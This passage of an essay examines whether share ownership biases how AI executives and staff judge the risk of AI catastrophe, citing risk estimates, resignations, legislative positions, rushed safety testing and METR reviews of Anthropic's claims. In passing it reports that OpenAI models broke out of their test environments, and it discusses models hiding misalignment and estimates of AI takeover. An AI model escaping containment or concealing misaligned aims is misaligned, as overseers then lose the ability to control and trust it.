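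In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate what these measures would achieve.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

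He estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimates are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, the delay has barely reduced Anthropic's lead and has given the world little extra time.

Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will require delaying it by many years. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate with China. The pause would also show China that the United States was serious. If China raced anyway, he would have American companies resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly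 reduce the risk, so his approach depends less on China's cooperation. Much of their disagreement is about how long a delay safety requires.

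## What AI executives and their staff have said and done

Amodei held about $20 billion of Anthropic shares when he called a pause undesirable, and a pause of many years would probably destroy much of their value. His preference for a short delay does not by itself show bias, because plenty of people who own no shares prefer one too. A better test is to compare what executives and staff have said and done over several years with what would be expected if wealth had biased them and if it had not.

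If equity lowers estimates of risk, people with larger stakes should report less danger than equally informed people with smaller ones, and each person's estimate should fall as their stake grows. If equity mainly biases choices about harms the holder would survive, estimates need not change, but we should expect companies to release models too early when outsiders would bear the harm from a mistake. If executives build because of their rivals, we should expect them to report a serious danger, keep building, and offer to slow down if the others do. If the shared-downside argument is right, anyone who reports a high risk of extinction will give up a lot of money to reduce it.

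### Estimates from people with and without shares

Axios repeated several well-known estimates in September 2026. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds an estimate from Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission.

| Speaker | Position | Year | Stated chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lina Khan | Government regulator | 2023 | About 15% | AI killing everyone |
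| Geoffrey Hinton | Scientist who left Google in 2023 | 2024 | 10–20% | Extinction |
| Elon Musk | Owner of an AI company | 2025 | Up to 20% | Extinction |
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder of Anthropic | 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization |
| Dario Amodei | The same | 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Evan Hubinger | Senior employee of Anthropic | 2026 | Above 10% | Extinction within ten years |

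The owners in the table report about as much danger as the regulator and the retired scientist, which would be surprising if wealth had a very large effect on stated estimates. A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed, because the speakers give round numbers, mean different outcomes by them and borrow from one another. (Musk said in 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton.) In the earlier example, lowering the estimate from 8 percent to 5 was enough to change an executive's decision, and these figures are too rough to show a 3-point difference.

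Following one person over time removes some of these differences. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in mid-2023 and at $183 billion in September 2025. New investors diluted the founders' holdings, but each founder still became many times richer. Amodei's estimate did not fall, but the later wording is vaguer, so he could have become less worried about extinction and more worried about other disasters without changing the number.

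Amodei's tone did change for a while. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a late-2024 article by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete, points to the 14,000-word essay on the benefits of AI that Amodei had just published, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely thought Amodei was the most sincerely worried AI chief apart from Musk, which made the change of emphasis more striking. But two years later, when Amodei was far richer, he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

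Altman's statements have changed much more. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June, while he was co-founding OpenAI, he said that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". By November 2023 he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and in a September 2024 essay the only drawback he named was disruption to jobs. In September 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environments, he and other OpenAI leaders warned that AI was entering a frightening phase.

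Altman sounded calmer in 2024 than in 2015, which seems to fit the belief explanation, but he told senators in May 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. He may have expected to get some. In the week of the 2024 essay, news outlets reported talks about giving him 7 percent, though he told staff there was no such plan. His salary, status and outside investments also depended on the company's success. But a growing shareholding can't explain why he sounded calmer in 2023.

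Sam Altman's statements about AI risk vary partly because he is addressing different audiences. In January 2023 he told an interviewer that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". In May he gave Congress a list of concerns that ranged from privacy to cybersecurity but left out extinction. Two weeks later he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. His actual estimate of the risk probably didn't shift back and forth like that in five months. If public statements vary this much with the occasion, a gradual change caused by money would be very hard to detect in them.

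Demis Hassabis also signed the 2023 statement. He sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 and has run it since as an executive of a much larger company, so he is closer than Amodei to being a salaried manager. In 2025 he called the chance of catastrophe "non-zero" and probably "non-negligible" but declined to give a figure. His answer is vague enough to fit almost any theory. Musk gives precise figures, but he is also a poor test because he was warning about AI by 2014 and most of his fortune came from cars and rockets.

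### Rich people who dismiss the danger

Lovely also found that Musk was the only current chief of one of the largest technology companies to state explicitly that AI could end humanity. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them "overhyped" in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose market value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. He told a reporter that AI worked no differently from a microwave and that he had never worried about it.

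Huang fits the belief explanation well, since few people have gained more from AI and he sees no danger in it. The others fit less well. Zuckerberg dismissed the danger long before AI models were an important product for his company. According to a book that Lovely cites, he tried in 2014 to get Musk to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do harm. He could have had that motive whether or not he believed AI was dangerous.

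The two groups also differed before AI made anyone rich. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind started AI companies because they expected the technology to be momentous, for good or ill. Zuckerberg and Bezos already had successful businesses before they turned to AI. This difference alone could produce the pattern Lovely found, even if money had no effect on anybody's beliefs. Lovely was asking whether talk of extinction is a sales technique, and his comparison is much better evidence on that question, because the men with the most to sell would presumably use such a technique.

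### The warnings of September and October 2026

Employees usually say less in public than their chiefs do, so the exchange that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation was unusual. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes the three main posts. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately". Hubinger agreed and gave his estimate of more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

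Senior employees generally own more shares, so Marks's remark is the opposite of what we would expect if equity simply made people complacent. It is one insider's impression and he cited no survey to support it, but he was well placed to judge.

It doesn't rule out a bias, however, because the senior staff may have been more worried to begin with. Suppose an early employee joined Anthropic because AI frightened her, and would put the risk at 20 percent if she owned no shares. A recent recruit would put it at 10 percent if he owned none. If a large fortune lowers her estimate by a quarter and a smaller one lowers his by a tenth, they report 15 percent and 9 percent. She is still more worried than he is, although money has biased her more. Senior staff also see unreleased models and hear about incidents that junior staff do not, which could justifiably raise their estimates.

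Hubinger also wrote in his post that Anthropic "is trying its best", but that it had no plan for controlling superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. If equity biases anything at Anthropic, it is more likely to bias the belief that the company is trying its best than his 10 percent figure.

Critics called the posts marketing for the coming share sale. Admitting that the company has no plan for controlling its own product is unlikely to help sell shares, though it may help attract researchers who care about safety. Coxon at least had little to gain. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he was accusing that company too.

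He complained mostly about competition. According to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he thought the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety. But he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared it would have to, and said colleagues sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pressing on. Anthropic had said shortly before that it was acting to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflicted.

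David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its major launches, left the company in early October. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, where layers of backup keep one person's error from causing a disaster. He also called his former colleagues smart and well-meaning. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

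Robinson's account fits commercial pressure on the whole company better than greed in any one person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had thrived by releasing products, finding problems and improving its safeguards, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures". His account also fits habit, since a company could keep using an approach that had worked before even if all its staff were on fixed salaries.

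Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, asked safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admitted that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings and believed what he needed to believe "so that I could keep doing the work I loved". This is a rare first-hand account of motivated reasoning about AI. Bengio was a university professor during those years, and the motive he names is love of the work, so his case suggests that the bias can be strong even without great wealth.

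Bengio was harder on the chief executives. Altman and Amodei had just given speeches to the UN Security Council much like his own, but he wrote that they did not act like "leaders who truly believe they have a choice". He accepted that shareholders and rivals constrain them. He also quoted Coxon's description of staff who assumed that the race would happen anyway, so they kept their heads down and made their own part of it as safe as they could. Bengio has an interest of his own, since he runs a nonprofit building a safer kind of AI and wants to recruit the people he is addressing.

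### Shares as a reason to keep quiet

Equity can also affect what people say without changing what they believe. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting about $2 million at risk. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity and would not. OpenAI then released former staff from the agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

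The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that special corporate governance arrangements would not be enough to change this. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risk, to stop using staff's earned equity to punish such criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

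Public statements underrepresent people who might lose money by speaking, and those who do speak tend to be the ones who care least about the money or worry most about the danger. Kokotajlo, for instance, put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 percent. His willingness to lose money by speaking shows that he believed this estimate but does not establish its accuracy.

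### What the companies did

Executives' decisions are harder to fake than their statements, but also harder to interpret. Someone who says the risk of ruin is 25 percent and keeps building could be sincere. The executive with a gamma of 1 would build at that risk if he thought all companies equally dangerous and was at least 84 percent sure that a rival would build. Someone who privately thinks the risk is zero would build too. An observer can tell the two apart by their decisions only when holding back would clearly reduce the danger, or when the executive could support a rule that also bound his rivals.

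California considered such a rule in 2024. SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill than SB 53, would have required the largest developers to take precautions against catastrophe and made them liable in court if they did not. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate these risks instead, although Altman had told Congress a year earlier that he wanted AI companies to need a licence. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it. The governor vetoed it. Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who both owned shares in their AI companies, were therefore friendlier to the bill than Altman, who had no shares in OpenAI. Their companies were behind OpenAI at the time, so a bill that slowed OpenAI might have helped them commercially.

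The clearest allegation about a particular release is the Washington Post's July 2024 report that OpenAI squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a May launch date, and invited staff to a launch party before the tests were finished. One employee said, "We basically failed at the process." A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not cut corners, but recognized that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting days to examine new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient.

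That answer may be partly true, because a computer can run in an hour tests that once took people weeks. But automation doesn't explain why the party was held before the results came in. GPT-4o was never likely to kill anyone at OpenAI, so the shared-downside argument gave its leaders no reason to wait. The episode is roughly what one would expect if a company gives more weight to its losses from delay than to a small risk to its users. Altman's personal shareholding cannot have been the cause, but most of the people working for him did own equity, and so did the investors he needed.

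OpenAI has also given up revenue for safety. At the end of September 2026, while preparing to go public, it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This is the strongest case on record of a leading company losing money to avoid a danger, and it is evidence against the idea that commercial pressure always overrides safety. However, the incidents of that summer had made another failure much more expensive, so shelving the launch may also have been in OpenAI's financial interest.

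### An outside check on Anthropic's claims

If equity distorts judgement inside a company, outsiders who review the same evidence should see more danger than the staff do. Anthropic has made something like this comparison possible. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), it argued that its models were very unlikely to be hiding severe and pervasive misalignment (aims their makers did not intend), and that the expected harm from the misalignment it knew about was low. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, then reviewed the argument.

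Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, mostly agreed with the report's conclusion and thought that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was probably low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect an increase in risk.

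METR and Anthropic therefore differ mainly in how confident they are. Overconfidence is a subtler bias than denial, if it is a bias at all. It could matter more with each new model, because a company that credits its own methods for its safety so far will rely on them once models are powerful enough to be dangerous. But people tend to be surer of their own reports than reviewers are, so METR would probably have found some overconfidence even in a company whose staff owned no shares in it.

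The October review was also a limited check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they saw only the evidence Anthropic chose to include. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had far more access for a second pair of reports in November, on whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk from the July models was low, but adds that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Crossing such a threshold can bring extra work and delay, so a company has a reason to judge that it hasn't happened yet. The evidence was ambiguous enough that honest people could disagree about it, and that ambiguity also makes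 motivated reasoning easier.

Readers can't judge the disagreement for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable in a race, but removing the evidence also protects the company's lead, and nobody outside can tell how much each motive counted.

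### Comparisons that could isolate equity

The record so far does not separate the effect of equity from at least three other factors. Worried people and optimists choose different employers, many of the leaders formed their views before they had any money, and everyone speaks partly to influence their audience. Anonymous surveys, especially repeated ones, would help with the third. Separating out the first two would require comparing people whose financial stakes differ for reasons unrelated to their opinions.

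Comparing Anthropic employees by hiring date could help test whether wealth affects how they judge AI risk. The company's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in its March 2025 funding round to $183 billion in its September 2025 round. Suppose two engineers each accepted shares worth $1 million, one at the earlier price and one at the later. At the offer price in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, the first would have roughly $18 million and the second $6 million, ignoring dilution. Engineers who joined within a few weeks of each other, on either side of the price change, probably had similar views about AI. Researchers could then survey both groups to see whether the richer one now sees less danger.

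Researchers could make the same use of the date when employees' shares vest. Coxon said that this happens after six months at Anthropic, so researchers could compare staff in their fifth month with staff in their seventh. Both groups expect to be rich, but only the second already has wealth to lose. In experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, fear of a loss distorted judgement more than hope of a gain, so a difference between the groups would be informative. The survey would have to keep anyone who resigned in the fifth month, as Coxon in effect did.

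Selling shares leaves a person as rich as before but less dependent on the company. Giving them to charity makes the donor less rich, though the donor may still want the price to rise. If people raise their estimates of risk after selling, their dependence on the company was probably keeping those estimates low, whereas if they do so after giving shares away, personal wealth was the more likely cause. The gift would have to be irrevocable, which the Anthropic founders' pledges are not. The founders also sold too little in November for a comparison of their statements before and after the flotation to be very informative.

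The flotation is more useful for studying ordinary staff, many of whom could suddenly sell. It would still take a lot of them to find a small effect. Suppose estimates within each group have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 2 points between people who sold and people who did not. They would need about

16 × 15² / 2² = 900

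people in each group. Asking the same people before and after the sale removes most of the permanent differences between them. If a person's two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the changes have a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, and 360 people in each group would be enough. No comparison of a handful of chief executives could come close to this.

A few individuals' risk estimates may be worth following over time. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, published detailed estimates in 2023, including a 22 percent chance that AI would take over. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, and Axios quotes him as expecting people to "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence built without better alignment. If he publishes new estimates for the same outcomes after a few years on the board, and discloses how much the company has paid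 him and in what form, readers could compare the two sets.

Since nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk, researchers could also ask about events whose outcomes will be known within months, such as whether a company's next model will get out of a test environment or whether outsiders will find a dangerous flaw in it after release. If employees with large holdings kept underestimating the likelihood of such events, and colleagues in similar jobs who had taken cash instead did not, that would be direct evidence that equity distorts judgement. An AI company could run this test on its own staff in a year.
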